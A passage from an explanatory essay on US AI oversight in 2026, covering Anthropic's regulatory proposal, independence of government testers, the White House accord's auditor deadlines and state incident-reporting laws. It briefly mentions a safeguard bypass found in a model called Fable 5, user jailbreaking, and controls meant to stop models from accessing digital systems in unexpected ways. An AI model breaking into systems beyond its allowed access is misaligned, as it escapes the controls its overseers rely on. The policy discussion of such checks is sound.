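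The November proposal includes provisions that a company seeking only its own advantage would probably have left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a developer from being sued. The proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. Sacks's alternative, which leaves safety to developers, fits badly with his position in June, when he defended officials for overruling a developer about its own product. Under that alternative, Amodei would have been entitled to leave Fable 5 running.

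Regulators can also lose their independence by working too closely with the companies they test. Anthropic has promised government testers staff to work beside them and a large amount of computing power. A tester who relies on both may be reluctant to fail the company's next model, particularly if government funding for testing stays as low as it is now. Congress could reduce this dependence by paying for the computing power itself. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. But keeping testers at a distance would be worse, because CAISI and AISI found serious flaws in Claude's safeguards by working closely with the engineers who built them.

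Congress has passed little of this so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House could still respond coldly to a bill.

### Auditors and incident reports

The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and on December 3 the White House announced the first dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

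| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

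The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House said the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That describes a model breaking into systems on its own, which is a different problem from a user jailbreaking a model. An auditor who happened to know Fable 5's cyber safeguards could still have given officials a second opinion on June 12, though Anthropic would have been paying the auditor.

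The task force that negotiated these dates might also help developers by giving them one group to deal with instead of several competing offices. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Anthropic may not consider the task force neutral, because Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against the company, is a vice chair.

State laws set firmer deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither would have helped much in June. Even if Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass on the day Fable 5 came out, the 72 hours would have ended on the day of the export order, and California's deadline would have fallen on June 24. The reports would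 have gone to state officials, not to Lutnick, and Amazon's finding might not have counted as a critical incident, since nobody had reported any harm from it. The White House had already heard from Amazon in June, and these laws would matter more if a developer discovered a serious incident itself and preferred to keep quiet.
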